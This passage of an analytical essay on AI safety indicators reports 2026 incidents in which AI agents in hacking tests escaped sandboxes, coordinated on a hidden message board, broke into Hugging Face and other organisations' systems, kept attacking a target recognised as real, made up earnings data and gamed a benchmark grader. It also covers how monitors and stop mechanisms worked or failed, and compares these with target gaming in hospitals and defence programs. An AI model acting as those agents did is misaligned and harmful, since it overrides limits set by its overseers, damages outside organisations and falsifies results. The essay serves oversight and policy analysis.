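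Few people would find that reassuring, because the deaths would all come at once. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that democracies have considered the chance of a single event killing many people as well as the average risk to each person. But the calculation at least produces a number that a legislature could debate and reject, while the phrase "significantly help" provides no such number.

Anthropic and its critics are closer than they sound on who should judge whether AI systems are safe. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers must justify their systems' safety and whether their arguments are good enough. But GovAI notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. If a regulator checks only whether a company follows its own framework, the company can stay compliant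 by changing the framework.

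## The 2026 containment failures and what outsiders could see

Company safety frameworks mostly set conditions for releasing a model. In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' computers during the companies' own tests, where those conditions hardly applied.

An agent is a model that acts through software, for example by running commands, often over many steps. Companies test agents in sandboxes that limit what they can reach. The tests in these incidents measured hacking ability, so both companies had switched off the filters that normally stop customers from using a model for attacks and relied mainly on the sandbox.

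### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI published the fullest account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26, five weeks after its first disclosure. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's understanding of the intrusion. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, published their own investigation of the models' behavior on the same day.

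In May OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. On May 12 an agent left a note for other agents on an internal server that supplied software to the sandboxes. Agents that were supposed to work alone began posting messages to each other on the server, and on May 26 one of them used the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May.

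By July 4 the agents were using the server so heavily that it crashed. The security team opened an incident the next day and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the message board. The people leading the response did not know about the board or understand what it meant, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. By July 8 the agents had a new message board and were back online.

One of those tests, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on the unsolved tasks searched other companies' systems for answers. On July 11 and 12 they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained limited private data, along with credentials for its messaging platform. They also used accounts on four other services, according to updates OpenAI (2026) added to its first disclosure. Between July 13 and 19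 they broke into OpenAI's own research network and gained full control of one cluster of machines. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on July 19. The company connected the alert to the intrusion on July 20 and went public on July 21.

The alert came 54 days after the first unintended internet access and eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's disclosure came quickly, two days after the alert, so anyone who judged the company by its speed of disclosure would have been looking at the shortest of the three intervals.

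### What Anthropic found when it looked

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of a total of three real organizations. The earliest cases dated from April.

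Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure.
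- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Opus 4.7 also worked out that its target was real but carried on. Mythos 5 suspected at first that it was on the real internet, then decided it wasn't, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. Mythos 5 did damage because it mistook the real world for a test, whereas the worry with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been that a model might behave well because it recognized one.

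Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on July 23, identified all three incidents the next day, notified the organizations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. The two organizations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, so a dashboard showing the share of clean runs would have read 99.996 percent. A count of known incidents would have been even more misleading, because it would have stayed at zero from April until Anthropic first looked in late July.

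Anthropic argues that its cases were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, since its models used an open path while OpenAI's broke through a barrier. This argument is mostly persuasive for Mythos 5 and the research model, but less so for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking a system it had recognized as real.

Meta made a similar disclosure in early August, again involving an outside testing company's mistake, according to a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu (*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). Anthropic announced its fourth case in September (Muncaster, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, 2026). In October, it disclosed that its agents had meddled with government websites during testing (Moon, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, 2026).

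OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on September 16. They included agents that uploaded files to public websites without asking, and a model that searched for other people's leaked credentials and then made up earnings data when it couldn't find the real figures, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). The earliest incident happened the previous October, eleven months before the public heard of it.

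### Two pauses and a second escape

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks while it strengthened its sandboxes. The pause covered its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training runs stayed on hold afterward, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also began to require monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in training or testing.

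The stronger isolation failed within weeks. On September 20 an agent in training, which should have seen only a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes but that the automatic shutdown did not work, and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until October 1.

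| Incident | First breach | When the company noticed | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | May 26 | One team in late May, a security alert on July 19 | July 21 |
| Anthropic and three organizations | April | July 23 to 24, in a review of old records | July 30 |
| OpenAI and the chatbot service | September 20 | 15 minutes later | By September 26 |

Detection had improved greatly between July and September, and the September breach apparently did far less harm. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety case had rested on two assumptions: the agent had no way to reach the live internet, and if it found one, the monitors would notice. The first assumption was false and the second held, but neither covered stopping the agent, which was the step that then failed.

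Having the assumptions in writing probably still helped. OpenAI could identify the one that was wrong, which gave it a clear reason to stop work.

### What the published indicators covered

Outsiders already had good evidence that these models could hack. The system card for Mythos 5 included two tests of the model's ability to find new software vulnerabilities. The UK AI Security Institute had found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were getting better at sustaining long, complicated cyber operations. But the danger depended just as much on the sandboxes, and no published figure measured how well they worked.

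The model that drove the Hugging Face intrusion had no system card because OpenAI never planned to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but without the protections that customers' versions have. OpenAI later found that the usual ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software could cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. An accurate behavior score for the customers' version could therefore have badly understated the risk inside the company.

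Tests that run agents one at a time would also have missed how the agents affected each other. Some agents read the message board, called the activity unethical and refused to join in. Their refusal did little to contain the others, because every agent that read the board could use what any one agent had discovered, so the average agent could be fairly well behaved while the group broke into Hugging Face.

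OpenAI's policies also left internal tests mostly uncovered. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* required adequate safeguards before deployment for models that reached "High" capability. It required them during development only for models that reached "Critical," the next level up. The company's newer policy for complying with California and EU law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, applies to internal models only in some cases.

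Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that experts quickly asked whether the incident had crossed the Critical threshold. One part of the definition covers a model that carries out an entirely new attack strategy against a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Once a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI's policy is to "halt further development" until it has specified suitable safeguards. The agents found previously unknown flaws without guidance. Whether Hugging Face was "well-defended" and whether the attack was new in the relevant sense are debatable, and a company with an expensive training program will be tempted to dispute both. On July 28 OpenAI said it would consider the question under the framework once its review was complete. By late August it was describing its next family of models, Astra, as possibly Critical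 for cybersecurity.

Anthropic had estimated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "very low" and raised that estimate only in September, after the incidents were public, so outsiders got no warning from it either.

The closest thing to a relevant indicator came out in the same week as the Hugging Face disclosure, when OpenAI reported on a new system for monitoring models that its own staff were using. When OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only low-severity ones. OpenAI had also just described pausing an unreleased model that left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning had not been running on the hacking tests, but a reader of those results would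 reasonably have felt reassured about internal monitoring. Readers can learn little from a high detection rate unless they also know what share of the company's activity the monitor covers.

The hacking test was meant to measure how dangerous the model was, but its score was suspect too. Most of the agents discussed in OpenAI's account had found the correct answer by looking up how to derive it. OpenAI's grader didn't check how agents reached their answers, so it presumably would have counted these as successes.

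### What the companies could have known at the time

It would be unfair to expect OpenAI to have foreseen the particular flaws its agents used, since nobody knew that some of them existed. The general danger was easier to foresee. Models had been cheating on tests for a decade, and this test gave capable models hacking tasks with the safeguards off, many of which might have had no solution.

OpenAI also had direct evidence. From late May, one team knew that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they shouldn't. As on the A-12, people close to the work had seen the problem, but the officials making the decision had not. Unlike on the A-12, there is no sign that anyone replaced the warning with a more favorable account. Axios covered the missed warnings in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and OpenAI accepts that some early signals should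 have led to a faster response.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had already studied the incident closely and used what it learned to make its monitors better at recognizing that kind of behavior. It is therefore unsurprising that they would detect this incident.

Anthropic's problem was simpler. Somebody could have tried to connect to the internet from the test machines to see whether they had access. Anthropic acknowledges that careful checks beforehand, or monitoring during the tests, would have helped. Many security experts told reporters that basic controls could have prevented the wider run of incidents.

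Counting successful internet connections from sandboxes that are supposed to have none would have exposed both companies' problems early. The correct count is zero, so the results would have needed little interpretation. OpenAI's count would have risen above zero on May 26 and Anthropic's in April. It would be better to also test the counter by deliberately opening a connection, since a broken counter also shows zero.

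### What the 35-second figure measures

In November, OpenAI described its new defenses in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually probe the sandboxes for weaknesses. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A system called Control Room can stop a research job within 35 seconds.

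凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Control Room stops a job. When a monitor or a person triggers a stop, Control Room marks the job as terminated. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software checks the job's permission and rejects the request. Some permissions are stored temporarily, which delays the rejection, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software rejects every request until the system is working again. So far, Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs.

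Thirty-five seconds is an improvement on September, when the automatic shutdown failed. But OpenAI's *Control Room* counts those seconds from "a decision to intervene," so the figure leaves out the time a person or an automated system takes to notice the problem and decide to act.

OpenAI's August rules allow much longer than 35 seconds. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Control Room's monitor can also pause a job without waiting for staff if the risk looks serious enough. The table applies both kinds of pause to the September breach, using Forkast's times.

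| | As it happened | 30-minute decision, then Control Room | Automatic decision, then Control Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time to decide and stop | About 150 minutes | 30 minutes 35 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Total | About 165 minutes | About 46 minutes | About 16 minutes |

Control Room would have made a large difference in September, when the monitor worked. It would have made almost no difference during the 54 days from May 26 to July 19, before the alert came, or in Anthropic's six runs, which had ended before anyone knew about them.

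Stopping a model's output also doesn't undo what the model has already done. The package that Mythos 5 published kept installing itself on strangers' computers whether or not the model was still running. An agent that has started a program on someone else's server may leave it behind.

Engineers have good reason to track halt time because it is easy to measure and improve. Outsiders would learn more from the time between an agent's first forbidden action and the moment it stops, though OpenAI would probably be much less comfortable publishing that figure. It would be measured in unannounced drills and reported with the number of drills in which nobody noticed the forbidden action.

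OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before the second pause ended, calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

### What companies have to tell regulators

Regulators in Europe and California can require companies to provide some of this information, and a US federal program asks for some of it, but in every case the company writes the account itself.

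| What the regulator receives | Who can verify it | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU model report | The European Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents and test the model | Normally by the time of release | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU serious-incident report | The AI Office | 2 to 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | As above |
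| California incident report | No routine inspection, though the attorney general can sue | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| California summary of risks from internal use | No routine inspection, though the attorney general can sue | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | $1 million per violation |
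| Access under the US voluntary framework | Federal reviewers | Up to 30 days before release | None in the order that created it |

The EU deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice that companies sign as a way to comply with the AI Act. The Act itself requires only that they report serious incidents "without undue delay." The California duties come from SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed.

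Incident deadlines run from the day the company discovers the incident. OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion one day after it made the connection, well within the five-day deadline. Anthropic notified the affected organizations three days after identifying its cases and the public after six. But just as a 35-second halt can follow a 54-day delay, a company can meet every incident deadline in the table and still take months to notice that its models are attacking people.

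Some of the definitions are also too narrow for incidents like these. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI defines systemic risk similarly, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot," and a company could plausibly conclude that California does not require it to report warning shots.

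Of the documents in the table, the summary of risks from internal use is best suited to this problem because it covers models the company itself uses. But it only summarizes the company's own assessment. Before July 23, even an honest summary from Anthropic would have left out intrusions that Anthropic didn't know about.

Little is public about the federal framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that the government had not released the details of its review process. The June executive order behind the framework disclaims any licensing requirement, but the framework may not be voluntary in practice. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three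 weeks. The framework applies to models on their way to release, so it presumably does not cover research models that will never be released.

### How regulators responded

Companies, not regulators, were the first to find the intrusions in all the main incidents. Hugging Face detected one, and the AI companies found the others. The best-known official inquiries came after the companies had published their accounts.

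By mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

The AI Act may not apply. It excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this puts the companies' tests outside the Commission's authority. The argument is strongest for OpenAI's main research model, which the company never planned to sell, and weaker for any model that already had customers when it was tested.

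The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions," but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, so it is a poor fit for an agent's accidental escape. The exclusion's purpose may offer a better argument for applying the Act. Lawmakers wanted to spare researchers from product rules while their work could affect nobody outside, and that reason no longer applies once an agent is inside another company's servers. A court might still hold the Commission to the wording. Timing is another difficulty, because the Commission's power to fine these companies began on August 2, after the intrusions that led to the July disclosures.

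The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer-protection inquiry that began in the summer. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

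Consumer-protection law fits this case poorly, because Hugging Face was not deceived about a product it had bought. But it lets the FTC compare a company's public safety claims with its internal records, whether or not an incident was large enough to report. California's reporting rules lack this kind of verification. Members of Congress have been promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill. A legal duty to be able to stop a model would address the same part of the problem as Control Room, with the same limits unless it also required companies to detect when a model needs stopping.

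### Whether disclosure worked

There is a good case that OpenAI's disclosure of July 21 worked. It led Anthropic to begin a review two days later, which uncovered intrusions going back to April. Two of the three victims had not noticed the intrusions, and the third had not reported it. Without OpenAI's disclosure, those organizations might still have been using credentials that had been stolen. OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their testing and agreed to outside scrutiny by METR, and Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's cooperation. No regulator's report form produced comparable results in those ten days.

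The case is weaker for OpenAI than for Anthropic. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI was partly choosing between explaining its role and waiting for someone else to uncover it. Its staff had seen signs in May, but it didn't publish them until August. Anthropic faced no such pressure from its victims, though it knew people were now asking whether other companies had the same problem.

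OpenAI has since said it aims to disclose cases voluntarily within six business days if they are ready, or 12 if they need a minor investigation. It has given no figure for complex cases involving other organizations, which will generally take longer. The Hugging Face intrusion would have been one of these.

The inquiries could also discourage other companies from searching their own test records. OpenAI and Anthropic face subpoenas and possible fines largely because of what they published, while a developer that never searched has nothing to disclose and has so far faced no consequences. Regulators can reduce that advantage by asking every large developer the question Anthropic asked itself on July 23, and by treating an admission that a company has not checked as worse than a report of six bad runs in 141,006.

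## What makes indicators trustworthy

Penalties can discourage a company from looking for bad news. Rewards distort indicators in a more ordinary way, whenever a manager can count only part of a job.

### Rewards for the part of a job that shows

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill basic skills for the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. The usual economic model could not settle the argument because it gave a worker only one task. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives the worker several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure.

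With two tasks and an accurate measure of one, their formula for the best reward is fairly simple:

reward = B₁ − k × B₂

B₁ is the value to the employer of one more hour of measured work, B₂ is the value of an hour of unmeasured work, and k is the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces.

Suppose an AI company can count the safety tests its staff complete but not the hours they spend investigating odd behavior that no test covers. An extra hour of testing is worth $100 to the company, and an hour of investigation is worth $150.

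| Follow-up displaced by each extra hour of testing | Best bonus per hour of testing |
|---|---|
| None | $100 |
| 30 minutes | $25 |
| 40 minutes | $0 |
| 60 minutes | −$50 |

In the last row, the company would do better to discourage extra testing, even though testing is useful and the count is perfectly accurate. If each hour of testing instead prompted 12 more minutes of follow-up, the best bonus would be $130.

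The paper's most extreme case is a homeowner who hires a remodeling contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, and the contractor can shift effort freely between the two, any bonus for speed will lead the contractor to put all their effort into speed, so the homeowner should pay a fixed price. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that home remodeling contracts rarely reward timely completion, while contracts for commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality, often do.

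This model assumes that people on fixed pay will work reasonably hard at whatever the employer asks. Real contractors also have consciences and reputations, so a small bonus for speed seldom makes them do poor work on a kitchen. But the frigate's shipbuilder behaved much as the model predicts when it submitted some blank documents to meet its contract deadlines.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong rewards, and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weaker rewards. At an AI company, this is an argument against letting people whose bonuses depend on launch dates decide whether a tester's vague doubt matters.

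### Targets in English hospitals

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, studied the star ratings that the British government gave every public health organization in England from 2001. Each rating combined about 50 kinds of targets. The government published the ratings, and managers whose organizations did badly risked losing their jobs. Reported performance improved dramatically.

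| Target | Reported result | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients spend less than four hours in the department | 77% in 2002, about 95% by spring 2004 | In 2004–05 the official figure was 96%, but only 77% of surveyed patients said they had been that quick |
| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes | Some services managed only 40% in 1999–2000; by 2003 the worst reached nearly 70% | Inspectors found "corrected" response times at a third of services |
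| Nobody waits over a year for planned hospital admission | Almost nobody did by March 2003 | Spot checks at 41 organizations found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at 3 |

The altered ambulance times were visible in the data. Normally the number of responses falls smoothly as response times get longer. At some services it jumped at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had changed the recorded times of slightly late arrivals to put them under the limit. Services also disagreed about which calls were life-threatening, and the share of emergency calls they put in that category ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent.

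Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of treating them within four hours, which tied up ambulances that other people needed. One target required a hospital to find an emergency patient a bed within 12 hours, and some staff met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

In the worst case, a hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients without reporting any false figures. It canceled and delayed follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and Bevan and Hood think that is probably an undercount.

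Different studies found gaming at between 7 and 33 percent of organizations, so most managers may have been honest, but nobody audited the figures systematically enough to know. Bevan and Hood call this the "audit hole" and suspect that the government had little wish to fill it because it also wanted good results.

The targets also did some good. The share of patients waiting more than a year was still 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. A research summary from LSE, Bevan's own university, quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins as having "no doubt" that the system worked, because waiting times in England fell "sharply and steadily." The gaming makes it hard to say how much of the improvement was real, but that is a reason to audit the figures. Bevan and Hood wanted to repair the system rather than abolish it.

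### Polaris and the charts nobody admitted using

Managers in England took their numbers very seriously. The US Navy's Polaris program of the late 1950s developed a nuclear missile for submerged submarines. It became famous for its numbers, but its staff apparently ignored them.

The numbers came from PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique. Planners drew a network of tasks showing which had to finish before others could start. For each task they collected an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic time, and calculated the expected time as (optimistic + 4 × most likely + pessimistic)/6. A task with estimates of 4, 6 and 14 weeks had an expected time of (4 + 24 + 14)/6 = 7 weeks. A computer then found the critical path and estimated when the whole project would finish. *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation*, the 1959 paper that introduced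 PERT, promised managers an assessment of progress, the validity of their plans and the effects of proposed changes.

When the political scientist Harvey Sapolsky asked who had used PERT, contractors' executives said they had not but thought the Navy's engineers had. The engineers thought the program evaluators had. The evaluators named the Navy's representatives at the plants, who said it must have been someone else. Laufer and Russell (2014) reprint this exchange and Sapolsky's conclusion that it did not matter whether PERT worked, only that certain people believed it did. That belief helped the program win money and priority, and kept comptrollers and auditors away.

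The publisher's summary of Sapolsky's *The Polaris System Development* (1972) is milder. It describes PERT as being as much a protection from outside interference as an effective management tool, which implies it was at least somewhat effective. The Navy's Special Projects Office, which ran Polaris, issued an instruction that shows officials had their audience in mind. The office ordered staff to use PERT uniformly and remarked that the Defense Secretary's office was "paying very close attention" to management techniques.

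People who worked with PERT have defended it. In *Some Reflections on PERT and Project Management* (Enright, Hamilton and Lehrer, 1990), Enright values it because it "forced one to think through the inter-dependencies," and Hamilton considers it useful for planning, though less so for control. Hamilton also recalls a tour of the Polaris office where someone explained that working managers already knew their problems and that PERT was most useful for presenting the program to Congress.

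Chao (2026), in *From Technical Solution to Managerial Transformation*, credits PERT with speeding up the work and giving engineers and managers a common language for uncertainty, and notes that the first Polaris missile was ready in July 1960, three years early. The early finish doesn't show that PERT was the cause, since the program also had high priority and strong leadership, and the original schedule may have been generous. Admiral William Raborn, the head of Polaris, publicized the PERT charts but evidently didn't rely on them, since Chao also mentions that he set up a separate branch to check actual progress against official reports.

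Engwall (2012), in *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution*, accepts Sapolsky's account but says planning techniques help people coordinate, win trust and make the future seem predictable. These three uses reconcile most of the testimony. The planners may have learned a good deal from drawing the network, even though visitors who admired the finished chart learned very little.

An impressive display is therefore weak evidence in either direction. Suppose that 90 percent of healthy programs have an impressive control room and so do 80 percent of failing ones. A visitor who gave a program a 50 percent chance of being healthy should raise that estimate only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8) = 53 percent after seeing an impressive control room. Protection from auditors is not a sign of quality either, since Polaris had it and succeeded, while on the A-12 it kept out the analysts who would have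 found the overrun.

### Whether reform worked after the A-12

The inquiry into the A-12 produced a list of changes that Abba, whose office helped carry them out, considers the most important for controlling costs:

- Reward program managers for showing the full range of cost, schedule and technical risks.
- Let the acquisition chief call on a pool of experts for special reviews.
- Close the gaps in oversight that secrecy had created.
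- Require a detailed plan for cost oversight before a program can pass a milestone.
- Give each military service a strong central office for cost measurement.
- Teach the case at the Pentagon's acquisition college.

Christensen and Templin compared the mean cost performance index (CPI) of 240 contracts when the work was about 20 percent complete with the mean at the end.

| Contracts | Number | CPI at 20% complete | Final CPI | Change |
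|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished by the end of 1991 | 147 | 0.996 | 0.951 | −0.045, significant |
| Started before that date, finished after it | 41 | 0.990 | 0.896 | −0.094, significant |
| Started after 1991 | 52 | 0.977 | 0.964 | −0.013, not significant |

The later contracts had an average final overrun of 4.4 percent, against 6.5 percent for the earlier ones, a gap that could easily be chance. The early figures differed more between the two groups. In the later contracts they started lower and then moved less, so an official who read them at the 20 percent point got a better idea of the final result. More honest reporting would have that effect even if the work itself cost just as much.

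There are reasons to doubt even this improvement. A contract that began after 1991 and was nearly finished in time for the study was probably fairly short. Long, troubled contracts were more likely to be unfinished or to fall in the middle group, which did worst. Also, only production contracts improved, and the A-12 was a development contract. The 24 later development contracts fell from 0.994 to 0.949, the same final value as the earlier development contracts. The average overrun on the later contracts still grew significantly, from $3.0 million to $15.8 million.

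Christensen and Templin speculate that the A-12's cancellation helped change the Pentagon's culture, but advise officials to keep using the old rules for spotting optimistic forecasts. Abba is more confident, citing an overall overrun of just 5.5 percent on the Pentagon's 115 largest contracts in April 2000. But those contracts were only 60 percent complete, and overruns usually grow.

A generation later, the Pentagon's delivery dates are still optimistic. GAO's July 2026 assessment found that only two of the programs it examined closely had officially postponed their first usable capability by more than a year, down from six the year before. The drop looked like progress, but eight other programs had postponed the tests, reviews or production decisions that must come first, and another six were still working out a new date. GAO concluded that the unchanged dates were doubtful and that the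 average wait of 12 years would probably grow.

Official dates can lag far behind a program's own estimates. The Columbia-class submarine's official date for first usable capability had slipped by six months, although the program estimated that the lead submarine was at least 18 months behind its contractual delivery date. The Air Force declared in October 2024 that its modernized KC-46A tanker had reached initial capability, but the program still lacks some of the required assets.

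### Access to the raw data

Outsiders with access to the underlying records can find problems quickly. A Pentagon analyst found the A-12 program's problems after one day with its cost data. In England, patient surveys and inspectors' visits revealed differences that the official reports had hidden.

Auditors can detect altered records by checking a random sample. If an ambulance service has altered 3 percent of its response times, an auditor who compares 100 randomly chosen records with the original call logs has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered time (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). This works only if the logs are intact and the service can't predict which records the auditor will pick. Bevan and Hood compare this uncertainty to that of drivers who may know where speed cameras are but not which ones are switched on.

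Software progress is harder to inspect than hardware progress. Enright remembered that the general manager at the missile maker Martin could walk out each morning, see which test station each missile had reached, and compare that with the status charts. But "there is no way that anybody can eyeball software status," he added. He described a contractor that had taken full credit for code it then had to rewrite, perhaps more than once, because the parts did not work together. An AI model is more like software in this respect, so its auditors need the test transcripts and a chance to run their own tests.

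Access does little good if decision-makers don't listen. The Pentagon's cost analysts used to work for the comptroller, which protected them from officials who wanted programs to go ahead but also kept them far from decision-makers. When they moved into the acquisition organization in 1989, Abba and his colleagues feared for their independence, but he says the new leaders demanded their analysis and program officials who didn't understand the cost data found themselves "on the spot." Abba is not a neutral witness to his own office's independence, but the A-12 warning did reach the acquisition chief within about nine days of the office seeing the data, which seems unlikely under the old arrangement.

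### Protection for people with bad news

Gary Christle, who brought the A-12 warning, had a secure career job and the support of his superiors. Newspapers called him "Pentagon Chicken Little," but his bosses nominated him for a presidential award. Most people with bad news have less protection. Until May 2024, for example, OpenAI's exit agreements let the company threaten departing employees' vested shares if they refused to agree not to criticize it. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists exposed them.

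Aviation has the best-known remedy. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misread the same approach and narrowly escaped, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA took over the reports in 1976.

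NASA has no power to punish pilots, and it removes names from their safety reports before sharing what it learns. The FAA agrees not to use the reports against the people who file them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. It will also generally waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The reports are voluntary, so their number can't measure how often something goes wrong. A rise may only mean that more pilots trust the system, and if a manager set a target for fewer reports, pilots would soon file fewer even if safety had not improved.

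AI whistleblower laws protect people who accuse an employer rather than people who admit a mistake. California's SB 53 bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and pass the reports it receives to their directors. European Union whistleblower protection has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026.

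SB 53's specific protections are for employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who maintained the server where OpenAI's agents posted messages might not qualify, although other employment laws could still help. The law would also do little for a tester who thinks a model seems slightly off, because such behavior breaks no rule and threatens no catastrophe. Nobody offers an engineer who misconfigured a sandbox the protection that pilots get for reporting their own mistakes. Developers could create something similar by funding a shared reporting service run by an organization that neither builds nor regulates AI.

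### Deciding in advance what a bad number will trigger

An indicator is easy to ignore if nothing has to happen when it turns bad. Enright complained of analysts who ran ten formulas and compiled enormous tables so that they never had to point out a problem themselves and could say "It was in the data" if one appeared later.

A rule made in advance removes that excuse. The Pentagon's post-A-12 rule is modest because it doesn't cancel anything. When a forecast is below the CPI-based one, the rule requires someone to explain in writing why the remaining work will go better than the work already done. The AI companies made much more ambitious promises to pause, then weakened them before having to keep them.

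The English targets show the danger of attaching severe penalties to a precise threshold. Managers knew the exact limit and could lose their jobs for missing it, and response times clustered just under eight minutes. The more people stand to lose by missing a threshold, the more reason they have to adjust the numbers they report. This may also be why weapons programs let interim milestones slip while keeping their official delivery dates.

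Bevan and Hood quote a description of most indicators as "tin openers rather than dials," meaning that they are useful for starting an investigation but not for concluding it. A bad number should therefore always trigger a response that the company can withstand, such as a two-week delay while an outsider looks at the raw data. The company is then more likely to keep its promise to act. Dismissals and fines should depend on what the investigation finds, especially on whether anyone altered the figures.

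### Checking old forecasts against what happened

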